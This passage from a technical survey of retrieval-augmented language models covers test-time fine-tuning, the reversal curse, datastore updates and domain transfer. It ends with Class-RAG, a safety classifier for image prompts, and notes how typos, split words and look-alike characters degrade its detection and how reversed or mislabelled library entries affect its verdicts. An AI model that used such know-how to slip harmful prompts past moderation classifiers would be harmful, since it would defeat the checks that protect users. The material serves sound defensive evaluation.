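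GPT-2 was not trained on most of the Pile, so these results mainly show the value of training on new text. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, was trained on all of it. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours. The table gives bits per byte after training on the neighbours as a percentage of the value before, so figures above 100% mean predictions got worse.

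| Test text | GPT-2 Large, 20 neighbours | GPT-Neo, 20 neighbours | GPT-Neo in the original study, 50 neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer code | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| European Parliament | 65% | 113% | 101% |
| Mathematics exercises | 72% | 101% | 101% |

Training GPT-Neo further on examples retrieved from its training data helped with code but not with parliamentary debates or mathematics. Programmers often copy code between projects, so some of the gain on code may come from near-duplicates. The code evaluation also covered only about 80% of the test texts.

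Hardt and Sun suggest that their method could help groups under-represented in the training data, because it improved results more on small parts of the Pile, such as the parliamentary debates, than on large ones. A simpler explanation, suggested by GPT-Neo's results, is that GPT-2 had seen little text of this kind before.

#### Cost per query

Hardt and Sun's search took 1.35 seconds on average, using 180 server processes. Training on the retrieved neighbours usually takes longer, and the time depends on their length. With the smallest GPT-2, 20 neighbours and an older graphics card, Zhou and colleagues needed about 13 seconds for each Wikipedia test text, 21 seconds for code and 733 seconds for books. GPT-Neo took about 100 seconds per code sample on a newer card.

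Some of this training is redundant. If several neighbours are nearly identical, each step repeats much the same change. Khamis and Maalouf (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*, instead choose a small set of texts whose weighted average embedding is close to that of the query. They minimise

‖q − Σ wᵢpᵢ‖²

where q is the query's embedding, the pᵢ are the embeddings of 200 retrieved candidates, and the weights wᵢ are at least zero and sum to 1. Once the set includes a text, a near-duplicate barely improves the match, so the method tends to skip it. The program then turns the weights into whole numbers of training steps. A text with a weight of 0.4 gets about 20 of 50 steps, and the program calculates a new gradient only for every second step on the same text.

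Given 1.75 seconds per query to select texts and train the smallest GPT-2, this method lowered bits per byte to 74.5% of the original value, compared with 78.4% for ordinary nearest neighbours. The advantage disappeared with more time. At 50 steps, SIFT, an earlier method that also avoids redundant texts, reached 65.9% in 6.4 seconds, while the new method reached 67.7% in 3.8 seconds.

### Facts learned in one direction

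A model may fail to use a fact even after seeing it many times. If it learns from "Plato taught Aristotle", it may be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that it is one case of a broader problem, which is that training teaches a model to use information for the task at hand but often not for other tasks that need it. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats passed food in a maze when they weren't hungry and later went straight to it when they were hungry.

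To study reversals, the team trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The training data also included the reverse ("fep are meeker than dax") for all but 200 of them. The models learned those 200 facts in their original direction and could reverse a fact when it appeared in the input. When the fact was missing from the input, they got almost none of the 200 reversals right.

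Another experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoding exercise. The models could recite these definitions and apply them when they were in the input, but failed to encode the unpractised symbols from memory. Each definition appeared in 65 training documents, so lack of exposure is a poor explanation for the failure.

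Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models an oracle, a retrieval system that always supplies a relevant document because the experimenters use their knowledge of the task to choose it. In the reversal test, for example, the oracle supplies the original statement of the fact. It usually added irrelevant documents, for a total of three to seven. The models had the oracle during both training and testing, and now did very well on the reversals and the unpractised symbols. Irrelevant documents alone gave almost no improvement on the reversals, and neither did training on more examples at a time, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant document.

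Having the right document was not enough by itself. One in eight of the reversal training documents stated a fact in both directions, so the models could practice reversing facts within a single document. Without such documents, accuracy on the 200 reversals was only about 12%, even with the oracle. A similar change to the codebook data lowered accuracy to about 6%. The oracle also helped less on two harder tests, one with more natural sentences and one in which agents had to find objects in a maze.

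In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), training and retrieval together worked better than either alone on one task, deciding which of two papers a researcher had cited. The original model scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and 54.9% with four of the researcher's past papers in its input. Training on other people's records raised these scores to 53.6% without the papers and 71.6% with them. The retrieved records were new to the model, so the result shows that learning the task first helps, but not whether it helps to retrieve examples the model was trained on.

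Developers can also address reversals during training. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in. These methods reduced the reversal curse only if training explicitly required the model to predict the first name in the fact, and the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Developers using this approach therefore have to anticipate how people will use a fact, whereas retrieval can supply the fact for uses nobody planned.

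### Searching without an oracle

A real search sometimes misses the right document. If it finds the document in a share h of cases, and accuracy is a with the document and b without it, overall accuracy is

h × a + (1 − h) × b

Suppose h is 0.6, a is 0.95 and b is 0.02. Overall accuracy is then about 58%, even though the model almost always uses the document correctly when it has it. Actual accuracy may be lower still, because a model that always had a relevant document during training has never practised recognising when all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, so it may rely on a wrong one.

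The relevant document can be hard to find because the question uses its information in a new way. For example, a question about what fep are meeker than shares the word "fep" with the fact that answers it. But each name in the reversal data appears in about 40 of the 20,000 facts on average, and a keyword search won't match "meeker" to its reverse, "fiercer". An embedding model might link the two words, but Lampinen and colleagues deliberately did not address the retrieval problem.

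Liu and Kim's grammar experiment used a real nearest-neighbour search. Randomly chosen sentences with the right grammatical structure helped with rare words at least as much as the most similar sentences without that structure. A search that ranks examples by topic could therefore miss the most helpful ones.

The experience relevant to an agent can change during a task. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compares retrieving records of past attempts once, at the start, with retrieving them at every step. Retrieving at every step allows the search to take into account what has happened so far, but the model has to reprocess its whole input each time.

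### An example seen only once

None of the three main experiments broke down its results by how often an example appeared in training, so none directly shows what happens to a case seen once. The methods' designs still suggest some differences. Suppose the training data includes one correctly labeled example of an unusual request. If the search finds it, REINA puts the label in the input, where the model can use it without having retained it in the weights. But the example has to rank among the top few results, and the other results may have a different label.

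Test-time training gives the same example about one step in 50. That step comes first if the example is the nearest neighbour, but later steps may push the weights in another direction. A single step may also be too small to teach the model a fact, as PretrainRL's limited success on PopQA suggests. Khamis and Maalouf's method could give a uniquely relevant example many more steps, but they did not test it on rare cases. Brief training seems better suited to learning the style and vocabulary of a kind of text, which many neighbours share.

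Putting a document in the input is the best option when a model must use a single example in a new way, because the model can then reverse a fact or combine it with the question. The codebook results support this indirectly. The models could not apply a definition from memory after 65 exposures, so one exposure is unlikely to be enough.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) provides the closest evidence on small numbers of examples. It compares fine-tuning a model with giving it labelled examples at the moment of use. The task was to sort items from Flipkart, an online shop, into categories. Performance was measured by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights rare and common categories equally.

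| Training data | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Retrieval method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| 10%, about three examples per category | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |

With few examples, retrieval did far better than fine-tuning. But it used a large general-purpose model, which probably already understood many category names, while the fine-tuned models were much smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the retrieved examples.

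Retrieved labels can also work against a rare category. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested language models on labelling documents and found that similar examples generally improved the results, while random examples made them worse in all 12 comparisons. The gains largely reflected the neighbours' labels. If a model mostly follows those labels, more common categories can outweigh one with a single stored example, much as common words outweigh a rare word in the kNN-LM. Retrieving examples separately for each category would ensure that the rare one is included, but on two of the datasets this gave worse results than an ordinary search with the same number of examples. That comparison used weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its size, so an improvement on a rare category would barely change the score.

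## Changing the datastore when the text changes

A language model's weights reflect the text that existed when developers trained it. Developers can move the model to a new field or a later year by replacing or extending its datastore instead of training it again. They only need to embed the new text and add it to the search index.

After the datastore changes, the embeddings still come from a model trained on the old text, and the base model still contributes to every answer. If a hospital pairs a model trained on news with a datastore of clinical notes, the system will still compare those notes using features learned from news.

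### Questions about events after training

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested models on events that happened after their training data ended. They used Wikipedia to track things that change often, such as company leadership and sports transfers, and stored each change between January 2024 and October 2025 as a short dated fact. One series lists the world's richest person, starting with Elon Musk on 1 January 2024, Bernard Arnault on 28 January and Jeff Bezos on 5 March. The questions about recent events came from these facts, so the datastore always covered them. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023.

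| Method | Events before 2024 | One recent fact | Several recent facts about one subject | Recent facts about several subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Chronos, the team's own system | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

Ordinary retrieval beat fine-tuning on all three kinds of recent question but harmed answers about earlier events far more, probably because the datastore contained nothing from before 2024. If someone asks who was the richest person in March 2014, the search returns people who held the title ten years later, and the model may pick one of them instead of Bill Gates. A kNN-LM's mixing formula would guarantee the model's own prediction some weight, but there is no such guarantee when irrelevant facts are put in the model's input. GPT-4o, the strongest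 of the three models in the study, was affected even more, falling from 61% to 10% on the older questions.

Chronos first works out which period a question is about, then ranks the stored facts by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time between a fact's date and that period, or zero if the date falls within it. The constant τ controls how quickly the second term shrinks as the date moves away from the period, and α balances similarity against date. Chronos also prompts the model to write down relevant older events from memory, and puts these on a timeline with the retrieved facts. With GPT-4o, leaving out the model's own recollections lowered the score on older questions from 64% to 6%. Leaving out the date scoring cost only two points there, though it cost between four and twelve points on recent questions. Most of the recovery on older questions therefore came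 from putting the model's own knowledge back into the input.

These test sets are small. The percentages are consistent with 111 questions about earlier events and 59 that combine several subjects. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

### Old questions, new documents

Search can still work well after a collection changes. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) used 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, to search ten collections of code and documentation. They searched snapshots of each collection from October 2024 and October 2025. In that year, LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

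The 2025 documents still supported all but one of the 640 separate facts that the answers depended on. Related projects had come to cover much of the same material, and LangChain's share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. The team used the same 14 search methods on both versions. For the 13 embedding models, the share of relevant documents among the top 50 results changed by no more than one percentage point. For BM25, which matches keywords, that share fell from 17.0% to 15.4%. The ranking of the top ten results got worse for 12 of the 14 methods, usually only slightly.

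This is good evidence that an existing embedding model can search reorganised documents. But the questions stayed the same, whereas programmers in 2025 would also have asked about features that did not exist in 2024. The study also used a language model to judge which documents were relevant, and it didn't test whether a system would have answered correctly.

### Moving a model to another field

In an older experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues compared using a new datastore with new training. They took a model trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on books.

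| System | Perplexity on books |
| --- | --- |
| Wikipedia model alone | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia model with a datastore of books | 20.47 |
| Model trained on books | 11.89 |

The datastore closed

(34.84 − 20.47) / (34.84 − 11.89) = 14.37 / 22.95

or about 63% of the gap. A table caption in the paper describes the improvement as 23 points, but that is the size of the whole gap. The share also depends on the scale. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the datastore closed only 49% of the gap. The neighbours needed a high λ here (0.65) because the model's own predictions were less useful on books.

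Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-2 models and the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. Further training on the articles lowered perplexity to 14.76 for the smallest model and 10.16 for the largest. Using the datastore instead lowered it to 15.62 and 11.30, which is 92% and 73% of the reduction from further training. These shares may be higher than the 63% in the earlier comparison because the web text GPT-2 was trained on is probably closer to Wikipedia than Wikipedia is to books. They might have been higher still with a λ above the fixed value of 0.25.

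Training on the new text also harmed other abilities. Average accuracy on nine classification tasks fell from about 67% to 61%, and accuracy at sorting questions by topic fell from 49% to 24%. With the datastore, the average stayed at about 67%. The smallest gap in perplexity may therefore not be the best basis for choosing between the methods.

#### Translation

Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, applied the method to a German-to-English system that had won a news translation competition. Each key represents the German sentence and the English translation so far, and its value is the next English token. The table gives BLEU scores.

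| Text | Tokens in the matching datastore | Model alone | With a news datastore | With a matching datastore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 5.7 million | 39.91 | 40.22 | 54.35 |
| Law | 18.3 million | 45.71 | 46.74 | 61.78 |
| Computing | 3.1 million | 37.98 | 40.27 | 45.82 |
| Koran | 0.45 million | 16.30 | 17.99 | 19.45 |
| Subtitles | 159 million | 29.21 | 29.23 | 31.73 |
| Average | | 33.82 | 34.89 | 42.63 |

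A relevant datastore helped far more than a large one. The matching datastores raised the average by 8.8 points, while 770 million tokens of news raised it by only 1.1. Subtitles had by far the largest matching datastore but the smallest gain, perhaps because film dialogue reuses standard phrases less than legal and medical documents do. Combining all the datastores raised the average by 9.2 points to 43.04, which is the gain the paper's abstract reports. Irrelevant entries therefore did little harm as long as relevant ones were also there.

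Other researchers had trained a separate model for each field, and these models scored 40.34 on average. The nearest-neighbour system beat that average without further training, but it also started from a stronger model. On the Koran and on subtitles, the news model beat the specialised models even without a datastore. Retrieval also made translation about 100 times slower when the datastore held billions of entries.

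### Training on permissive text and storing the rest

Developers can also decide for legal reasons which text to put in the weights and which in a datastore, since a copyrighted book is much easier to remove from a datastore than from a model's weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a model only on text in the public domain or under licences that allow almost any use. They put copyrighted and private text in datastores that the model could search but had not trained on.

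Their main model, SILO, had 1.3 billion weights and a training collection of about 100 billion tokens, 59% of them computer code and 27% legal text. They compared it with Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, which includes a lot of copyrighted material. The two models performed about equally well on the kinds of text in SILO's training collection. On court documents, SILO's perplexity was 5.7 and Pythia's was 5.6. On old books, SILO's was 12.5 and Pythia's was 13.1.

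The team then tested SILO on eight other kinds of text, each with its own matching datastore of up to a billion tokens. These are some of the perplexities:

| Test text | SILO alone | SILO with retrieved text in its input | SILO as a kNN-LM | Pythia alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
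| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Modern books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the kNN-LM closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, but the share ranged from 28% on modern books to 210% on clinical notes, where SILO with a datastore did much better than Pythia. Some of the largest gains probably came from repeated wording. In one of the paper's examples, the system predicts part of an email about when an interview will be available by retrieving an almost identical notice about another interview. Pythia had no datastore in this comparison, and when the team gave it one, it improved too and beat SILO again.

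Placing retrieved text in the input closed only 27% of the gap. Min and colleagues attribute this partly to SILO's difficulty with unfamiliar text, since the model has to process the retrieved passage to benefit from it. In a kNN-LM, the stored next words affect the prediction directly. This test measured next-word prediction, so it doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that passages in the input helped Mistral-7B more on questions that combine facts.

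Min and colleagues suggest that larger datastores could close the remaining gap with Pythia, but there may not be enough relevant text. On Wikipedia, perplexity fell by about 0.6 each time the datastore doubled, from 16.8 with 51 million entries to 14.2 with about a billion. At that rate, matching Pythia would take nearly nine more doublings, or around 400 billion entries. English Wikipedia has only a few billion tokens, so nearly all the new entries would have to come from less relevant sources. The billion-entry system was already about 26 times slower than the model alone, even with the fastest search setting, though the team's computer had unusually slow storage.

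#### Removing an author's books

To test the effect of removing an author's work, the team measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books. The datastore contained about a billion tokens of modern books, with or without the other six in the series, and never included the book being tested.

| System | Average perplexity on the seven books |
| --- | --- |
| SILO alone | 17.4 |
| With a datastore that excludes the series | 16.5 |
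| With a datastore that includes the other six books | 12.9 |
| Pythia alone | 10.1 |

Six novels make up only about a thousandth of a datastore of this size, yet they account for 3.6 of the 4.5 points gained. A few relevant entries can therefore matter more than a huge number of others. In one example from the sixth book, the missing word is "Azkaban", a prison, and the closest stored passage comes from the fourth book and continues with the same name. But Azkaban appears many times in the series, so this example doesn't show whether retrieval would work for a name that the datastore contains only once.

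Removal works here because SILO's training collection excluded the series. Deleting the books would leave any quotations from them in reviews or news articles, which developers would have to find separately. The experiment measures how well the system predicts another book in the series, not whether it can still reproduce passages from the deleted ones.

### When no stored example is relevant

Even a good datastore will have nothing useful for some inputs, but a fixed λ gives the neighbours the same weight on every input. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.2 in each of two contexts, while the neighbours give it 0.8 in one and zero in the other. The model's perplexity on these two words is 5. The best fixed λ is one third, which lowers perplexity only to 4.3. Using a λ of 0.95 where the neighbours help and 0.05 where they don't lowers it to 2.6.

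These cases are hard to tell apart without knowing the right word. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the similarity between the current context and its nearest stored entry. They sorted the contexts in a validation set by this similarity, divided them into 32 equal groups and chose the best λ for each. For a new context, the system looks up the λ of the matching group. This needs no additional network and adds almost no time. The network by He and colleagues also varied λ, but it used only the context, not the search results.

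Drozdov and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103 and on PG-19, a collection of old books. They repeated the tests after removing stored passages that shared at least eight consecutive tokens with the evaluation text.

| System | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103, overlap removed | PG-19 | PG-19, overlap removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 18.65 | 18.65 | 50.95 | 50.95 |
| Fixed λ | 16.12 | 18.05 | 43.93 | 44.97 |
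| λ set by similarity | 15.50 | 18.03 | 43.58 | 44.78 |

On WikiText-103, setting λ by similarity lowered perplexity by a further 4%, but removing the overlapping passages eliminated almost all of that improvement and about three quarters of the datastore's original gain. The method seems to have worked there mainly by giving near-copies more weight. On PG-19, where books overlap less, most of the datastore's gain remained, but adjusting λ added little. The method should therefore help with rare cases that recur almost word for word, but may not help when the wording differs.

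Both tests used a model, datastore and evaluation text from the same source, so the results don't show how well the remedy works after a change of field. The boundaries between the groups also come from validation text. If new inputs are far from every stored entry, they will all fall into the group with the lowest similarity, and the system will rely mostly on the base model. This limits the damage from useless neighbours, but the base model may be no better prepared for the new text. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) covers changes of field. It combines a weight based on distance with a datastore that changes as the system runs, and reports translations at least as good as those of earlier nearest-neighbour systems.

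### When the embedding no longer fits

New entries can solve the problem only if the search finds them. A company's new chief executive is an easy case, because the new fact resembles earlier announcements and an existing embedding can place it near questions about the company. A change is harder to handle if it causes the embedding to place an input near the wrong entries or fail to capture a distinction that has become important. Developers can check for this by adding a correct entry and searching for it with differently worded questions. If the search keeps missing it, adding more entries of the same kind is unlikely to help much.

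The embedding seems to adapt better than the base model when the text changes from one ordinary field of English to another. Min and colleagues replaced each of these parts of SILO with the corresponding part of Pythia, which had trained on text like that in the tests. Replacing the base model improved perplexity a lot, while replacing the embedding made little difference. So an embedding learned mostly from code and law could still find useful neighbours in quite different text.

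In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu and colleagues note that embeddings often fail to separate events that differ mainly in their dates. According to *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), searching by meaning also often returns outdated documents. Setting λ by similarity would not correct this problem and could make it worse, because an old statement about a company's chief executive may match a current question almost perfectly. Deleting the old statement would help with questions about the present but remove the answer to questions about the past, so it is safer to keep both the old and new statements and search by date.

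Some phrases also change what they refer to. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives the example of an embedding model trained on data from 2018, which places "current US president" near "Donald Trump". While Joe Biden was in office, such a model could have favoured documents about Trump even if the datastore had plenty about Biden. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

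In specialist fields, new terms can replace old ones. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) addresses this in clinical, legal and scientific text by retrieving older labelled examples and using thesauri and a language model to connect old and new terms. It reports that this consistently works better than other ways of adapting to changes over time, and that a single warning sign, such as the model's uncertainty, is often not enough to detect those changes. A safety classifier that searches labelled examples has a similar problem when people describe a familiar kind of attack in unfamiliar language.

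If developers have to change the embedding model, they lose much of the convenience of a datastore. They have to embed every stored text again, because embeddings from different models are not generally comparable. In a kNN-LM whose keys come from the base model, even training the base model further can make the existing keys unreliable.

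## Class-RAG, a safety classifier with a library of labelled examples

Safety classifiers need frequent updates because people find new ways to ask for harmful content and companies revise what they prohibit. Retraining a classifier typically takes days or weeks. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a Meta system in *Class-RAG* that developers can update within minutes or hours by adding labelled examples to a library. They tested it by having it label prompts for image generators as safe or unsafe.

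### From a prompt to a verdict

The library has a safe part and an unsafe part. Each entry has a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. When a new prompt arrives, the system embeds it and finds the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. It gives a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B these four examples, with their labels and explanations, followed by the new prompt. The model outputs a single token, and the probability of "unsafe" is the prompt's score. Developers can block every prompt that scores above some threshold.

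Class-RAG takes two examples from each part of the library so that safe entries don't crowd out unsafe ones, the way common words crowd out rare ones in the kNN-LM. But this also means it retrieves two unsafe examples for every harmless prompt, even if nothing in the unsafe part resembles the prompt.

Chen and colleagues built the original library from CoPro, a public collection of unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites, which has 61,128 training prompts. For each concept in CoPro, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the most central prompt of each, then did the same with the unsafe prompts. This gave them 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries.

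A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the explanations. It received the label along with the prompt, so it would also have justified a wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, an entry about a surgeon guiding a scalpel is labelled unsafe, with the explanation that it might glorify self-harm, while an almost identical entry is labelled safe, with the explanation that it is neutral and professional. Another entry has what looks like an error message in place of an explanation.

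Llama-3-70B also wrote the classifier's training answers. Each gives the verdict first, then cites the supporting examples and explains the reasoning. Models usually reason before they answer, but putting the verdict first lets the system stop after one token. The classifier therefore writes no reasoning when in use, and anyone trying to understand a verdict can consult only the four retrieved examples.

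About 12% of the training prompts were also library entries. With REINA, Wang and colleagues removed each training prompt from its own search results, but the Class-RAG paper does not mention doing this. If the team left these matches in, the classifier could sometimes have learned to copy a label instead of comparing examples.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Chen and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. An AUPRC of 1 means that every unsafe prompt ranks above every safe one. Random ranking gives an AUPRC of about the share of unsafe prompts in the test.

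The table compares Class-RAG with WPIE, a small moderation model from Meta, and with a plain classifier, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on CoPro without retrieved examples. The enlarged library has 1,691 more entries.

| Test prompts | WPIE | Plain classifier | Class-RAG, original library | Class-RAG, enlarged library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPro | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| CoPro, average with altered versions | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 | not reported |
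| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| I2P++ | 0.361 | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, average with altered versions | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |

One table in the paper misprints the last figure as 0.912. The nine scores in that column average 0.677, which matches the text.

The plain classifier already scored 1.000 on ordinary CoPro prompts, so retrieval could not improve the score. Class-RAG did somewhat better on average on altered versions of the prompts, which contain typing errors, extra spaces, look-alike characters and similar changes. On a second CoPro test set, which the team labels out-of-distribution, its lead was smaller, at 0.920 against 0.915, and the plain classifier did better when words were merged or split. Such changes can also disrupt the search. In one example, spaces were inserted inside the words of a caption about a clock tower, and the search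 returned two entries about old men, one about a dancer at a festival and one about a giggling child.

I2P++ combines the 4,703 unsafe prompts in I2P with photograph captions from the COCO collection. Chen and colleagues assumed that all the captions were safe. About 16% of I2P++ is therefore unsafe, and random ranking would score about 0.16. The plain classifier scored 0.165, hardly better than chance.

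Class-RAG did better with no examples than with its original library, scoring 0.377 rather than 0.229 on I2P++ and 0.959 rather than 0.917 on Unsafe Diffusion. Irrelevant examples made the classifier worse, much as a datastore from the wrong field raised perplexity for the kNN-LM. About a quarter of the rise on I2P++ from 0.229 to 0.791 therefore only made up for the harm done by the original library.

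### Where the added examples came from

The team took the 1,691 new entries from the validation parts of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, which made up 30% of each dataset, and tested on the other 70%. The classifier's weights had not been trained on the test prompts, but the enlarged library contained many examples from the same sources. This reasonably simulates a company that discovers a new kind of harmful prompt, labels some examples and then receives more of the same. It does not test how the system handles a kind of prompt that nobody has labelled yet.

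Another problem is that all the unsafe prompts in I2P++ come from one collection and all the safe ones from another, so a classifier can do well by recognising which collection a prompt resembles. A photograph's caption will usually have other captions as its nearest safe neighbours, and the match in style may be enough to decide the verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching style rather than judging harm.

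Chen and colleagues also did not train the plain classifier on the 1,691 examples. The results show that Class-RAG could use new examples without retraining, but not whether it used them better than a retrained classifier would have.

For rare cases, the biggest limitation is how the team selected the new entries. They sorted the safe and the unsafe validation prompts into 1,000 clusters each, then discarded any cluster with fewer than two prompts, which removed nine safe clusters and 300 unsafe ones. An unsafe prompt with no similar prompt in the validation data, the equivalent of Feldman's singletons, never entered the library. The experiment therefore doesn't test adding a single example of a new attack, which is one of the main ways developers might use such a system.

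### What to put in the library

To study the effect of size, Chen and colleagues made smaller versions of the set of new entries by clustering it again. On unaltered I2P++ prompts, AUPRC rose as follows:

| New entries | 0 | 212 | 425 | 850 | 1,691 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUPRC | 0.229 | 0.548 | 0.634 | 0.685 | 0.791 |

The first 212 entries produced more than half of the gain. The last doubling added 0.106, more than either of the previous two, so the benefit had not levelled off.

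Showing the classifier more examples at a time helped less than enlarging the library. With the enlarged library, AUPRC was 0.795 with two examples, 0.791 with four and 0.839 with eight. Extra examples helped more with altered text. When spaces split the words, AUPRC rose from 0.516 with two examples to 0.724 with eight. But each extra example lengthens the input for every prompt, whereas a larger library mainly takes up storage.

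*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger libraries. Its system, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, sorts posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. It retrieves the 16 labelled posts nearest to a new post, and each votes for its own label if its similarity to the new post meets a threshold set separately for each stored post. If none qualifies to vote, a person reviews the new post. No language model reads the retrieved posts.

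Increasing this library from 1,000 to 40,000 posts raised macro F1 from 64.0 to 83.8. The team then kept the size at 40,000 and varied the balance of labels. When the most common label had eight times as many posts as the least common, macro F1 fell to 69.3, and recall for the label the system recognised worst fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Near-duplicates also lowered macro F1, to 69.5 when three quarters of the library was in groups of similar posts.

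Class-RAG avoids part of this problem by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples. However, it picks the two unsafe examples from all kinds of unsafe prompts. If the library has hundreds of violent prompts and one example of an unusual attack, Class-RAG retrieves that example only if it is one of the two unsafe examples nearest to the input.

Similarity in topic is also a poor guide to risk. Lu and colleagues' system had a precision of 67.4% on unsafe posts when they embedded the posts directly, and 87.7% when they embedded a structured summary that kept the suspicious phrases word for word. The most similar examples may not be the best ones to choose. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared ways of choosing past decisions from the social network Bluesky to put in a model's input. On randomly chosen posts, typical examples of each violation worked better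 than random examples or those most similar to the post.

### Reversed labels and false alarms

A developer who adds an example needs the classifier to follow it. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library, removed the explanations and reran the CoPro test. A classifier that relied entirely on its examples would have reversed all its classifications.

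| Correct label | Prompts | Called unsafe with the reversed library | Verdicts reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,145 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 7,961 | 12.29% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which taught the model to recognise unsafe content regardless of the examples. Another reading of the table is that in both rows the examples contradicted the model's training and the model usually answered "unsafe".

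This asymmetry helps security because entries wrongly labelled "safe" would not easily make the classifier accept an obviously harmful prompt. But it also makes false alarms hard to correct. If the classifier blocks a harmless question about surgery, the test suggests that adding the question to the library with the label "safe" will often fail to fix the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles to follow safe examples.

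The 12.29% figure probably underestimates how often such a correction would work. Most of the unsafe prompts in the test really were unsafe by CoPro's standards, so the classifier had strong evidence against calling them safe. A false alarm is more likely to be a borderline case, and a real correction would include an explanation. Developers can also look for a misleading unsafe entry and delete it. If the error comes from the weights, deleting entries will not help, and they have to raise the threshold or retrain the model.

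### When almost every input is safe

False alarms matter more in use than in these tests, because real users send far fewer unsafe inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unsafe, and the classifier catches 90% of unsafe inputs but also flags 1% of safe ones. In a million inputs, 100 are unsafe and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe inputs, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

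90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If people reviewed every input that raised an alarm, they would look at about 112 inputs for each unsafe one they found. If the system blocked those inputs automatically, more than 99% of the blocked ones would be harmless.

The general formula is

precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of inputs that are unsafe, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of safe inputs that it flags. With the same c and f, but with 16% of inputs unsafe as in I2P++, precision would be 94%. An AUPRC measured on such a test therefore says little about how many alarms will be correct in use.

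A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a GPT model given typical examples of violations flagged 0.93% of safe posts, though the other models flagged none. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 safe inputs. The I2P++ test set has roughly 17,600 safe prompts, so a classifier with that rate would flag only one or two of them, too few to measure the rate reliably.

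If many false alarms resemble one another, adding safe examples could reduce them, because one entry might correct a whole group. But Class-RAG followed this kind of change poorly in the reversed-label test.

### When the rules change

When a company changes its rules, the correct labels of old examples can change too. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 posts. New exemptions, such as one for people expressing sadness about a lost relationship, moved 10,000 posts to a lower risk level. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels.

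| System | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
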